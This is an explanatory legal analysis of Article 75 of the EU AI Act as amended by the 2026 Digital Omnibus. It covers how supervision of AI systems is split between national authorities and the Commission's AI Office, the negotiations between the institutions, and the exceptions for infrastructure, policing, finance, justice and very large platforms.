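# AI Office supervision of AI systems under Article 75 of the EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

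## How the 2024 AI Act divided supervision between national authorities and the AI Office

The AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 75 determines whether national authorities or the European Commission's AI Office supervises certain AI products. A 2026 amendment replaced the article's main paragraph a few days before it was due to apply.

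Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells a chatbot built on it. The company has one set of duties for the model and another for the chatbot, and some authority has to check both. If the chatbot's answers harm vulnerable users, the fault may lie in how the company trained the model, in the instructions and filters it added, or in a mix of the two. An inspector who can examine only the chatbot may never find the fault.

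### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Under the Act, the chatbot is an "AI system" and the model it runs on is a "general-purpose AI model". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The drafters wanted to keep the two notions apart for legal certainty, according to *Recital 97*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law.

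The Act also distinguishes between companies that make AI and those that use it. *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a purely personal activity, such as chatting with a bot at home. A firm that sells its own hiring tool is a provider, and an employer who screens applicants with it is a deployer.

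Most AI systems face no specific requirements under the Act. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an assessment by an outside body. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, hiring, policing, border control and the courts, unless its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

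An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside both annexes. Its provider must still comply with the bans in Article 5, which cover harmful manipulation, and with the transparency duties in Article 50.

### Checking products already on the market

The Act uses market surveillance, a method borrowed from product safety, to enforce these duties. Authorities check products that companies are already selling and step in when something is wrong, rather than licensing each product in advance.

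The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out the general rules. Under its Article 14, authorities can demand technical documents and access to embedded software, inspect without notice, and enter business premises. They can also buy samples under a false identity and take them apart. If an authority finds that a product endangers users or breaks the rules, it first orders the company to fix the problem within a set period. If the company does not, the authority must ensure that the product is restricted, banned, withdrawn or recalled. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall gets it back from people who already have it. The AI Act's definition of recall also includes disabling the use of an AI system.

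The authority must state the exact grounds for any order and, except in urgent cases, give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing it.

Member states run this whole scheme. They give their own authorities the powers, and may require an authority to go to court before using some of them. The 2019 regulation also leaves penalties to national law, although the European Union acknowledged in a recital that differences in sanctions were one of the main reasons for inadequate deterrence.

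Article 74 of the AI Act extended the 2019 market surveillance regulation to AI. Authorities must read the regulation's references to products as references to AI systems, and the companies they can act against include providers and deployers. Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, and many of these would be existing supervisors. Product-safety authorities kept responsibility for the Annex I products in their sectors. Financial supervisors would oversee the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. For policing, migration and justice, member states had to choose data protection authorities or bodies meeting equivalent conditions.

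Article 74 also added powers suited to software. Providers of high-risk systems must give the authority access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data. The authority can access source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

By contrast, Article 88 gave the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models and required it to entrust this work to the AI Office. The drafters reasoned that expertise on such models would be concentrated at EU level. The Commission can request a provider's documentation, test the model through a programming interface or its source code, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

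### Article 75 as first written

The chatbot company has a problem because the Commission supervises its model under Article 88, while national authorities supervise its chatbot under Article 74. Article 75(1) dealt with this case in two sentences.

The paragraph's first condition was that the AI system be "based on a general-purpose AI model". This was wider than the article's heading, which referred to general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning products that can themselves serve a variety of purposes. A tool that only sorts CVs would meet this condition if it were built on a general-purpose model.

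The Act also set the condition that the model and the system "are developed by the same provider". A company that builds a chatbot on its own model meets this condition. A start-up that builds a chatbot on a licensed model does not, so its chatbot stays under the supervision of national authorities. Corporate groups were harder to classify. The Act defines a provider as a person or body, so a parent company that trains the model and a subsidiary that sells the chatbot appear to be two providers. The recital on this rule did not settle the question, because it used "provided" where the article used "developed".

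If both conditions held, the AI Office had "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" of the system with the Act's obligations, including the bans, the transparency duties and the high-risk rules. However, the paragraph referred to the system's compliance, which left it unclear whether the AI Office could also pursue a deployer for misusing the system.

For these tasks, the second sentence gave the AI Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" found in the enforcement section of the Act (Articles 74 to 84) and in the 2019 regulation. This did not make the Office such an authority, because the Act defines a market surveillance authority as a national one. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to member-state delegates, argued that the AI Office was therefore not subject to the same independence requirements as national authorities.

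The rule for companies that make both the model and the product is meant to avoid "overlapping competences", according to recital 161. Without it, the AI Office would examine the company's model while authorities in up to 27 countries examined its chatbot, many of them asking for the same documents. With it, one body can examine the two together and trace a bad answer back to its source. The case for singling out these companies is weakened, however, because the AI Office supervises the model whoever builds on it, so a start-up's chatbot raises the same need to examine both layers.

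For those other cases, the drafters relied on cooperation. Paragraph 2 covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as a general assistant that an employer could use to rank job applicants. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate the system. It must also inform the other national authorities and the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives.

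Under paragraph 3, a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because, despite all appropriate efforts, it cannot get information about the underlying model. This could happen with a hiring tool if the model's maker is a different company and refuses to hand over the information. The AI Office must respond within 30 days, but it decides which information is relevant and therefore supplied. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 75* shows that the 2026 amendment did not change the wording of either paragraph.

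### What the wording left unsettled

Article 75(1) gave the AI Office powers without taking any away from national authorities. It referred only to "powers", whereas Article 88 referred to "exclusive powers". Article 74 also made no exception for AI systems developed by the same provider as their underlying model. On a literal reading, a national authority and the AI Office could both have investigated the same chatbot and reached different conclusions.

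Recital 161 supports the opposite reading. It places supervision of same-provider systems at EU level and leaves national authorities responsible "in all other cases". This is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, but a recital can only help to interpret an article and cannot add a rule that the article lacks. A company facing two investigations could therefore have relied on the recital in its argument, with no certainty of winning.

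The overlap was sharpest where Article 74 had already named a supervisor. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring system on it, Article 74 assigned that system to the financial supervisor, Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over it, and neither article had priority. Providers also had to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incidents happened, with no separate channel to the AI Office for same-provider systems.

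The Act also left a gap in procedure, because the steps in Article 79 were meant for national authorities. An authority evaluates a suspect system and, if it finds a breach, gives the company at most 15 working days to correct it. If the company does too little, the authority restricts the system on "its national market" and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

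This procedure makes no sense when the AI Office acts as the national authority, because the Office has no national market and the Commission would be ruling on a measure taken by part of itself. The 2019 regulation requires authorities to tell a company which remedies it has under the law of "the Member State concerned", but challenges to Commission decisions go to the EU's Court of Justice. The regulation also relies on each member state to give inspectors the power to enter a building, and the Act did not explain who would give that power to AI Office inspectors. Lawyers could have adapted some of these steps by analogy, but that would have been a weak basis for searching offices or pulling a product from 27 markets. For models, by contrast, the Act had separate articles on information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and the provider's procedural rights.

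Fines were the most awkward gap. Article 99 left penalties for AI systems to the member states, within ceilings set by the Act:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the banned practices
- up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information

The higher of the two figures applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that sold a chatbot using banned manipulative techniques could therefore be fined up to €700 million under national law.

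It was unclear whether the AI Office could have imposed that fine. Article 99 gave it no such role and lies outside the section whose powers the AI Office could use. The 2019 regulation lists a power to impose penalties, but those penalties come from national law, and the Act did not specify which country's law the AI Office would use.

That leaves Article 101, which lets the Commission itself fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The chatbot company is also a model provider, but the article probably doesn't cover its chatbot. One of the grounds for a fine, an infringement of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", sounds broad. However, the other grounds all concern requests and evaluations relating to models, and recital 169 ties these fines to the duties of model providers.

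On the most natural reading, the AI Office could order the chatbot off the market but had no secure basis for fining the company that sold it. National authorities could still have imposed the fine if they had kept their parallel powers. Otherwise, companies that make both the model and the product, including the largest in the field, would have faced a weaker deterrent than a start-up building on someone else's model.

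This division of supervision was never tested in practice. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 113 staggered its application, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) gives the resulting dates. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, and the rules on models, governance and most penalties from 2 August 2025. The Annex I route to high-risk status was due to apply from 2 August 2027, and everything else from 2 August 2026. Article 113 does not list Chapter IX among its exceptions, so Article 75, which is in that chapter, was due to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. The same date governed Article 88, and Article 113 expressly delayed the Commission's fines under Article 101, so model providers had binding duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

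In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting paragraph 1 of Article 75. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, brought a new version into force on 27 July, six days before the original would have taken effect.

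## The Commission's November 2025 proposal and the first reactions

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It described the amendments as technical, and many dealt with deadlines and paperwork. The changes to Article 75 went further and would have made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. They would also have put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

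The main differences between the 2024 rules and the European Union's text of the proposal were:

| | 2024 rules | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office has powers, and national authorities may have them too | AI Office has exclusive competence |
| Such systems in Annex I products | No exception | National authorities stay in charge |
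| AI in very large online platforms and search engines | No special rule | AI Office has exclusive competence, whoever made the model |
| National authorities' duty to assist | Cooperation in specific cases | General duty to cooperate actively in enforcement |
| Outside assessment before sale | Mainly by approved testing bodies | By the Commission, which may delegate it |
| AI Office's power to fine providers of AI systems | Unclear | Commission to set the rules later |

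### What the AI Office would take over

The words "exclusively competent for the supervision and enforcement" in the new paragraph ruled out the parallel investigations that the 2024 text had arguably allowed. The Commission also dropped "general-purpose" from the article's heading, so the heading matched the paragraph's wider scope.

The Commission kept the same-provider condition, so the uncertainty about corporate groups remained. It also made no exception for areas that the 2024 Act had assigned to specialised supervisors. A bank's credit-scoring system built on the bank's own general-purpose model would have moved from the financial supervisor to the AI Office. Police software would also have moved to the AI Office if the company providing it had trained the underlying model itself. Parliament and the Council later negotiated further exceptions.

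The proposed article made one exception, for AI systems "related to" products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. If a model developer sold a talking toy that ran on its own model, the national toy-safety authority would supervise it. The Commission reasoned that sectoral authorities were already responsible for these products. The exception applied whether or not the system was high-risk, so it could cover a fairly harmless AI feature in a machine or a lift.

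The rule for platforms and search engines was entirely new. It applied to services that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office would supervise any AI system that is such a service or forms part of one, whether or not the system used a general-purpose model and regardless of who made the model. The rule could cover a social network's feed-ranking algorithm, or a shopping assistant that a large marketplace had built on a licensed model. If a small marketplace built the same assistant, national authorities would supervise it.

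The Commission did not define when a system is "integrated" into a platform. A company might offer one assistant both inside its social network and as a separate app, and it was unclear whether the AI Office would supervise both versions.

Recital 15 of the proposal explained how the AI Act and the Digital Services Act would work together. A platform's risk assessment, safeguards and audits under the Digital Services Act would be "the first point of entry" for assessing its AI, although the AI Office could still investigate breaches afterwards. Authorities would take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. They could use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agreed, so an official who found a banned AI practice during a Digital Services Act investigation might have needed the company's consent to use the evidence under the AI Act. This requirement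 would have removed much of the benefit of having one institution enforce both laws.

### How it would enforce the rules

National authorities would have to "cooperate actively" with the AI Office, especially when it needed to take action on their territory. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for member states dated 15 December, compared this duty to competition law and gave on-site investigations as an example. The example suggests that national authorities would help AI Office inspectors get into a company's building.

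The Commission also wanted to assess some AI systems before they went on sale. Certain high-risk systems need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body confirms that they meet the Act's requirements. For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Commission would do this assessment itself at the provider's expense, or have an approved testing body do it on the Commission's behalf.

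Few systems would have needed this assessment, because outside Annex I the requirement applies only to biometric systems, such as tools for recognising faces or emotions. But the Commission would first approve those systems and later decide whether they broke the rules, so finding a breach could mean admitting that its own assessment had been wrong.

The proposal's biggest gap concerned the AI Office's powers, which the Commission would define in an implementing act (detailed rules adopted under an existing law). The act would cover procedures and fines, with fines kept within the ceilings of Article 99. The proposal established that the AI Office should be able to fine providers of AI systems, but it set no deadline for the act, so it was unclear when the Office could start. If the Office's exclusive competence had taken effect first, national authorities would have lost the power to fine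 these companies before the Office gained it.

The proposal also left unclear how much the implementing act would decide. The proposed article gave the AI Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority", but according to recital 16, the implementing act would define *which* of the powers in the 2019 market surveillance regulation the Office received. The difference would matter to a company facing an inspection. The Commission also did not name the procedure through which member states would vote on this implementing act, although it named one for an implementing act elsewhere in the proposal.

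### The Commission's reasons

A central part of the Commission's case was that few people have the skills to examine general-purpose models, and that the AI Office's staff could use what they learned about a model to assess the products built on it. The Commission expected this expertise to matter more as companies built more AI agents, which can act and make decisions on their own.

On platforms, the European Commission's *Digital package*, a set of questions and answers, argued for consistency with the Digital Services Act, saying the change would let the Commission align its enforcement priorities under that law and the AI Act.

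The Commission also wanted to avoid having 27 countries interpret the same rules differently for the same product, since companies typically release systems based on large models in all member states at once. Many countries were dividing market surveillance among several authorities. With the AI Office in charge, a provider would deal with one regulator.

There was some demand for more central oversight. In a Commission survey of companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, 57% expected fragmented governance to be a problem. But the survey received only 44 responses, almost half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies, just 13% reported uncertainty about which authority was responsible for them. Many member states also asked for more central oversight because they were short of money and specialists.

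Start-ups had also complained of "inconsistent enforcement across Member States" in the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a consultation response sent a month before the proposal. The Commission's solution would have done little for most of them. A start-up that builds on a licensed model would still face national authorities in every country where it sells, while the company licensing out the model would have a single regulator for its own products.

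National delays strengthened the Commission's case. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of these choices, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had not announced their choices or put them into law. These delays were a good reason to doubt that all 27 countries would be ready in August 2026, but a weaker argument for a permanent transfer. Each country still had to set up an authority for the systems that the AI Office would not supervise, and the AI Office itself had to hire people and write procedures.

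### The staffing estimate

The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks. It could fill 15 by moving existing staff but would need new people for the other 38. Fifty of the posts were for enforcement and three for an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can test systems before launch. Only five were for officials or temporary staff, and the rest were for contract staff and experts on loan from national administrations.

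In its December slides, the European Commission told member states that they would need 117 posts in total if they kept the task. It assumed that 17 countries would each need one technical specialist. The other ten (the five largest countries and five with active AI industries) would each need a team of ten.

The Commission then subtracted 55 posts at EU level, two more than it had requested. It valued the remaining 62 posts at €30 an hour, or €60,000 a year each, and estimated a saving of about €3.7 million a year.

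The result depends heavily on the size of the national teams, for which the Commission gave no workload data. If the ten larger teams had five members instead of ten, the total would be 67 posts and the saving in staff would almost disappear.

The €3.7 million saving is also doubtful because the Commission applied the same hourly cost to national and EU staff. The proposal's financial statement budgets about €5.8 million for the 53 EU posts in 2027, or roughly €109,000 each. At €60,000 each, the 117 national posts would cost about €7 million, so the saving would be closer to €1.2 million.

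Even that assumes member states could do without all 117 people. But the Commission itself assured them that the staff they had already assigned would still be useful, because national authorities would continue to supervise other AI systems. A small country with one AI specialist would still need that specialist, who might now have to help the AI Office as well. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the savings estimates for the whole package as "overly simplistic and one-sided", which is a fair description of this estimate.

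The comparison illustrates an inefficiency, since 27 authorities would otherwise each need people who understand the same complex products, but it does not show that 50 enforcement posts are enough. The Commission expected the AI Office to supervise at least 230 AI systems, plus up to 100 systems in platforms that use general-purpose models. That is between six and seven systems per post, before counting hundreds of smaller tools that platforms use. The Commission acknowledged that the number could be much higher.

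The Commission did not compare its plan with other ways of dividing supervision, such as giving the AI Office the lead while letting national authorities step in. It prepared no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully test.

### The dispute over independence

Member states asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough for its new role, and whether it should become a separate agency. Article 70 requires their own authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, according to *The AI Act*, an overview of member states' duties (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024).

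The Commission replied that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the same independence requirements do not apply. It also argued that the special rule on who supervises AI in policing, migration and justice does not apply when the Act itself designates the supervisor.

This is probably a correct reading of the text, since the Act reserves the term for national authorities. Any reference to the AI Office means the Commission, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act.

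However, the argument explains only why the existing rule does not bind the AI Office, not why an office with the same powers should be exempt from the same standard. The Commission has a conflict of interest of its own, because it both promotes and polices the European AI industry. In the proposal, it set out its ambition to make the EU "an AI continent", and ordering a successful European chatbot off the market would not serve that ambition.

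The Commission was also selective about which duties came with the powers. In the same slides, it accepted that the AI Office must follow all the rules on cooperation between market surveillance authorities, even though the Office is not one. It is hard to see why those rules should apply to the Office if a duty of impartiality does not.

A better argument for the Commission was that it already enforces competition law and the EU's other digital laws without a separate agency. The EU treaties require it to be independent, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. These safeguards protect against pressure from a government or a company, but less against a conflict between the Commission's own goals. Such a conflict matters most for systems used by police, border guards and courts, where the 2024 Act had set the strictest conditions for choosing a supervisor. An explicit duty of impartiality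 in Article 75 would have addressed much of this concern without creating an agency.

### The data protection authorities' objections

Data protection authorities were more worried about what would happen if the AI Office did nothing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. They set out their shared position in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026.

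The two bodies agreed that supervision of these systems would benefit from centralisation and welcomed the duty to cooperate. But they doubted that this duty would let national authorities open a case "if the AI Office has not already acted or does not want to".

The Commission's explanation supports their reading, since it described the duty as a way for national authorities to assist with the Commission's investigations. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers in one country. The national authority could send its evidence to the AI Office, but if the Office was busy with other cases, the authority could neither order changes nor impose a fine.

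Letting national authorities step in might bring back the conflicting decisions that the proposal was meant to prevent. They could avoid most of this problem by first asking the AI Office to act and proceeding on their own only if it did not respond by a deadline. The amended law contains a procedure for national requests.

The EDPB and EDPS also wanted lawmakers to specify more clearly which types of general-purpose models would trigger exclusive competence. The Act already defined such models, and a borderline model caused little trouble when both national authorities and the AI Office had powers. With exclusive competence, however, a company could contest a national order by arguing that its model was general-purpose, or an AI Office order by arguing that it was not.

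They also asked the AI Office to coordinate closely with data protection authorities when a system put privacy at risk. The AI Act leaves those authorities' powers under data protection law unchanged. The promise of a single regulator therefore applied only to the AI Act, and a chatbot company could still face a national privacy investigation into the same product.

Under the 2024 Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the AI systems that EU institutions provide or use. The Commission confirmed this in recital 14 of its proposal but put no exception in Article 75 itself. Read literally, the article would have made the AI Office the only supervisor of a chatbot used by the Commission's own staff if the same provider had developed both the chatbot and its underlying model.

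The EDPB and EDPS asked for the exception to go into Article 75. This is hard to object to, because the Commission already agreed on the substance. The change would still leave a difficult case, in which an EU agency uses the same commercial chatbot as millions of other people. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the EDPS supervises the chatbot itself or only the agency's use of it.

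## How Parliament and Council changed the proposal, and which AI systems the law now covers

The Commission's proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member-state governments vote. Both accepted that the AI Office should be the only supervisor of many companies that build AI systems on their own models. The dispute was over how far the Office's supervision should extend into areas such as policing, banking and energy, and whether it should cover businesses that only use the systems.

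### What governments objected to

Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, led the Council's drafting. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, extended the rule from a single provider to "providers that are part of the same undertaking", meaning companies that form one economic unit. It also left AI for critical infrastructure to national authorities. For systems built on a company's own model, the AI Office would enforce providers' duties, but would enforce deployers' duties only if the deployer belonged to the same undertaking as the provider.

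Many governments wanted more, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Austria objected most strongly. It argued that only an independent national authority should inspect AI systems in policing, migration and the courts, because inspectors see a great deal of an organisation's data and internal processes. In its view, the AI Office was not independent from political functions. Austria added that police forces might train models for their own use, which would make them providers under the Commission's supervision. It wanted to exempt all high-risk systems in these areas from that supervision and to keep enforcement of the Act's bans at national level.

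The Netherlands also feared that AI Office inspectors would enter the premises of national public bodies. It expected the problem to grow as smaller organisations became able to train general-purpose models, because each organisation that trained one would take its products out of national supervision. Poland similarly argued that most supervision would pass to the Commission if a few model developers came to dominate the market.

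Germany supported central supervision for large platforms and for companies that develop the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". But it did not want the AI Office to displace financial supervisors, and it criticised the rule's basic design, which assigns a supervisor according to who developed the model rather than how risky the system is. This criticism is hard to answer, because two hiring tools that are equally dangerous to job applicants can have different supervisors if one company trained its own model and the other licensed one.

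Austria's legal argument was weaker. Austria claimed that high-risk systems could not fall under Article 75, because a high-risk system needs a specific intended purpose while a general-purpose system serves many. But paragraph 1 covers any system *based on* a general-purpose model, including one with a single purpose.

Some countries objected to the new paragraph, but Spain did not. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office to cases with a cross-border element.

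### From the Council's position to the final law

The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 5 March, partly met the critics' objections. It added an exception for systems provided by police forces, border authorities, courts and financial institutions, on the grounds that national authorities should stay responsible where sector-specific supervision exists. Member states' ambassadors approved the Council's position on 13 March. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* described it as putting the brakes on the Commission's ambitions, but the changes to Article 75 were fairly limited. The Council kept the AI Office's exclusive competence and the rule on platforms.

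Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that Parliament's draft also contained new exceptions for national authorities. Both institutions wanted exceptions, so the negotiators mainly had to settle which ones. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

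The Council's March draft exempted AI systems that judicial authorities provide, which would have covered few products because courts rarely develop AI themselves. The final law exempts high-risk systems for the administration of justice, whoever makes them.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the EU published it in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

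### Systems built on a company's own model

Point (a) of the new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems based on general-purpose models if the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. The European Union attached four exceptions, which leave the following to national authorities:

- AI systems related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I
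- high-risk AI systems for critical infrastructure
- AI systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- high-risk AI systems for the administration of justice

The infrastructure exception covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers redefined "safety component" in the same regulation. Under the new definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that shuts down an overloaded power line would qualify, but a tool that only forecasts electricity prices for traders probably would not. A model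 developer that sold both would therefore probably answer to a national authority for the shutdown software and to the AI Office for the forecasting tool.

The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is badly drafted. Its condition refers to Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions, while the rule on police and border authorities is in Article 74(8). If the condition applied to all three groups, the exception would have practically no effect for police and border authorities. The sensible reading is that it applies only to financial institutions. The March draft supports this reading because it attached the condition to financial institutions alone. But a police force that wanted to avoid supervision by the AI Office would still have to argue for it.

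The exception is also narrower than Austria and Germany had wanted, because it covers only systems that these organisations *provide*. National authorities supervise a system that a police force builds on its own model, but the AI Office supervises a technology company that sells the police a system built on the company's model. Commercial suppliers probably provide much of the AI that police forces use, so the exception leaves much of Austria's concern unaddressed.

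For banks, Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems directly connected with financial services. A bank's credit-scoring system therefore stays with the financial supervisor, even if the bank trained the underlying model. This answers a question Ireland raised in its comments. A hiring tool the bank built on the same model would go to the AI Office.

The justice exception covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. It doesn't cover systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, which are listed in the same point of Annex III. The AI Office supervises these election systems if they meet the own-model condition. The Netherlands also asked for an exception for systems that decide on public benefits, but the law does not contain one.

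### What counts as the same undertaking

The 2024 text left it unclear whether a parent company and its subsidiary could count as one provider. Poland warned that a developer could avoid AI Office supervision by putting its model and its products into legally separate companies while keeping full control of both. It wanted the law to be based on how the companies were actually related rather than on their legal form.

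The word "undertaking" largely achieves this. In EU competition law, it means an economic unit that can consist of several companies. The Court of Justice looks at whether one company has decisive influence over another's conduct, and presumes that a parent has such influence if it owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary. The AI Office should therefore supervise a wholly owned subsidiary that sells a chatbot built on its parent's model.

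Czechia and Italy still wanted a definition. Czechia noted that the Act's article on fines uses "undertaking" for a single offender, and Italy suggested that "group" might be clearer. Lawmakers kept "undertaking" and did not define it in Article 75. This makes the rule harder to avoid, because the test depends on actual control, but it leaves companies with looser ties less certain whether the rule applies to them. Suppose a software company owns 30% of a model developer and builds its main product on the developer's model. A minority stake does not usually amount to decisive influence, but it can if it comes with special voting rights or a say over the developer's strategy. An authority might have to read the shareholder agreement to know whether it could open a case.

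### Businesses that use the systems

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers providers, and it covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. If a model developer uses its own hiring tool to recruit staff, the AI Office supervises both the tool and the developer's use of it. If an unrelated employer buys the tool, a national authority supervises the employer.

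This means the AI Office does not supervise thousands of ordinary businesses and public bodies, which was one of the main Dutch demands. It also splits some cases between two authorities. If a hiring tool keeps rejecting older applicants, the cause may be the tool's design or an employer's failure to follow the instructions. The AI Office can act against the developer and the national authority against the employer, so neither can deal with the whole case alone. Central supervision was supposed to avoid such splits, but this one is probably justified because it leaves local employers to local authorities.

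The deployer rule also helps clarify who supervises AI used by EU institutions, which fall under the EDPS. The data protection authorities had asked for an exception in Article 75, but lawmakers left it in recital 31. The recital excludes systems that EU institutions place on the market, put into service or use. Read literally, this could remove a commercial chatbot from the AI Office's supervision as soon as one EU agency subscribed to it, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. The deployer rule suggests a better reading, with the AI Office supervising the chatbot's provider and the EDPS supervising how the agency uses it.

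### AI in very large platforms and search engines

Point (b) keeps the Commission's rule on platforms. The AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are integrated into, a designated very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model.

The four exceptions apply only to point (a). Suppose a bank trains its own model, builds a credit-scoring system on it, and integrates the system into the checkout of a designated marketplace. The system would stay with the financial supervisor under point (a), but it goes to the AI Office under point (b), which has no exception for financial supervisors. Lawmakers may have considered such cases too rare to matter, but shopping platforms that offer loans could make them more common.

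Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters, opposed giving the AI Office exclusive competence here. It proposed that the Office should act only if the authority in the platform's home country had not acted on the same infringement. This resembled the division of work under the Digital Services Act, and Ireland argued that the EU should see whether that division worked before centralising further. Germany supported exclusive competence, and the rule stayed.

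Ireland kept part of the work, because the limit on deployers also applies to platforms. If a social network uses another company's image generator, the AI Office supervises the company that provides the generator. The social network is a separate deployer, so national authorities enforce its duties under the AI Act, such as labelling deepfakes. This is odd, since the platform's size and influence were the reason for bringing in the AI Office. This can change if the platform offers the generator under its own name, because it may then count as the provider.

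Lawmakers did not define "integrated" either, but this matters little for many chatbots. Grok, for example, runs on its developer's own model and is built into X, a social network that the Commission designated in 2023. The AI Office can therefore supervise the version inside X under point (b) and a separate app under point (a). The definition matters more for an assistant built on a licensed model, because the AI Office would supervise the version inside a platform while national authorities would still supervise a separate app.

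A chatbot that searches the web could also become a designated search engine itself if it had enough users in the EU. For a chatbot built on its provider's own model, designation would add duties under the Digital Services Act but would not normally change the supervisor under the AI Act. For a chatbot built on a licensed model, designation would move supervision from national authorities to the AI Office.

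### How the AI Act and the Digital Services Act fit together

Recital 32 keeps the order the Commission proposed, in which a platform's risk assessment, safeguards and audits under the Digital Services Act come first. If a video platform's recommendation system pushes harmful content to teenagers, the Commission would first look at how the platform had assessed and dealt with that risk. The officials handling the case may ask the AI Office whether the system breaks one of the AI Act's bans.

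The recital also keeps the rule that authorities need the company's consent before they use information from one regime in the other. The new Article 75a(8) appears stricter, because it limits the use of information collected under the AI Office's new powers to the purposes of the AI Act and doesn't mention consent. An article takes precedence over a recital, so a company's consent may not be enough to let officials reuse that information in a Digital Services Act case.

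Authorities must also respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. A platform might still receive more than one fine, for instance one for failing to assess a risk and another for using a banned manipulative technique. Under the recital, authorities should also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account so that the total is proportionate, which would make little sense if a second fine were always unlawful. It is for the courts to decide how much the two cases may overlap.

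### Who supervises what

The table applies these rules to some common cases. "National" means the authority the member state has made responsible for that kind of system.

| AI system | Supervisor of the provider | Supervisor of an unrelated business that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A model developer's own chatbot | AI Office | National |
| A model developer's own hiring tool | AI Office | National |
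| A start-up's hiring tool on a licensed model | National | National |
| A subsidiary's chatbot on its parent's model | AI Office | National |
| A model developer's safety system for a power grid | National | National |
| A chatbot that a bank buys from a model developer | AI Office | National (for the bank) |
| Another company's AI inside a designated platform | AI Office | National (for the platform) |

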